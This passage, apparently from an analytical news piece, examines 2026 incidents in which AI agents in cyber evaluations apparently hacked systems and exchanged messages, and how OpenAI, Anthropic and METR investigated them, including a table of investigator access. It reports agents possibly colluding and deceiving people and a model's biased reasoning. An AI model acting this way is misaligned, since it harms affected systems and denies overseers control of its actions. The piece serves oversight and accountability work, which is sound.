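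The figure of 44 is little help in estimating how common such behaviour is, because the number of jobs in which nothing went wrong isn't reported with it. The incidents also can't be used to decide between the two readings of the Hugging Face attack, since similar training may produce similar propensities in different companies' models, but similar shortcuts with security will also lead to similar accidents.

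After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated environments. It also looked for the cause of the biased reasoning that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had shown during its incident, but could not identify a single root cause. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Because the audits were meant to find such problems, this is stronger evidence of undiscovered behaviour than surprise among outsiders.

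The same study contains evidence against the assumption that each new model will be worse. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and suspects that changes in training are responsible. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and biased reasoning is only part of the problem. Still, the study compares several models, while Cotra argues from one dramatic incident.

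### What a full investigation would ask

Before the August report, METR had proposed what an investigation of such an incident should cover. The Decoder summarises the questions under two headings:

- *The behaviour.* Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards? How did the agents' reasoning develop? Did they deceive people or collude with each other? Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?
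- *The cause.* Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? Did it appear suddenly? Would the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause?

The August investigation covered most of the questions about the behaviour but none about the cause. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed. METR had also listed the access investigators would need, which the table compares with the access they got.

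| What METR asked for | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the scope |
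| Experiments that remove parts of the training data (helpful for a deeper investigation) | Outside the scope |

The first missing item matters most for judging future risk. Transcripts show what the agents did in one week, but repeated runs could show how often they would do it again and what would stop them. Some readers objected to the terms as a whole and argued that AI companies should give investigators the kind of access and independence that aviation accident investigators have.

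The terms of outside reviews at Anthropic have varied too. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms for later work. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the speed of AI research, not the hacking incidents. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

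### What the developers did

OpenAI halted its cyber evaluations on 19 July, when it noticed the suspicious activity, and later took the main model out of use. It had already paused once that month, after the shared service failed on 4 July. When it restarted on 7 July, it had repaired the weakness it knew about, but the agents could still exchange messages.

Deactivating the main model removes any risk from running it again, but also prevents the repeat tests that would best explain what the model did. Running those tests in a sealed environment would preserve most of the safety benefit and still provide the evidence.

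By November the debate had turned to the pace of AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown in response to the year's hacking incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. METR was conducting a separate investigation of the incidents. Meanwhile, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October.
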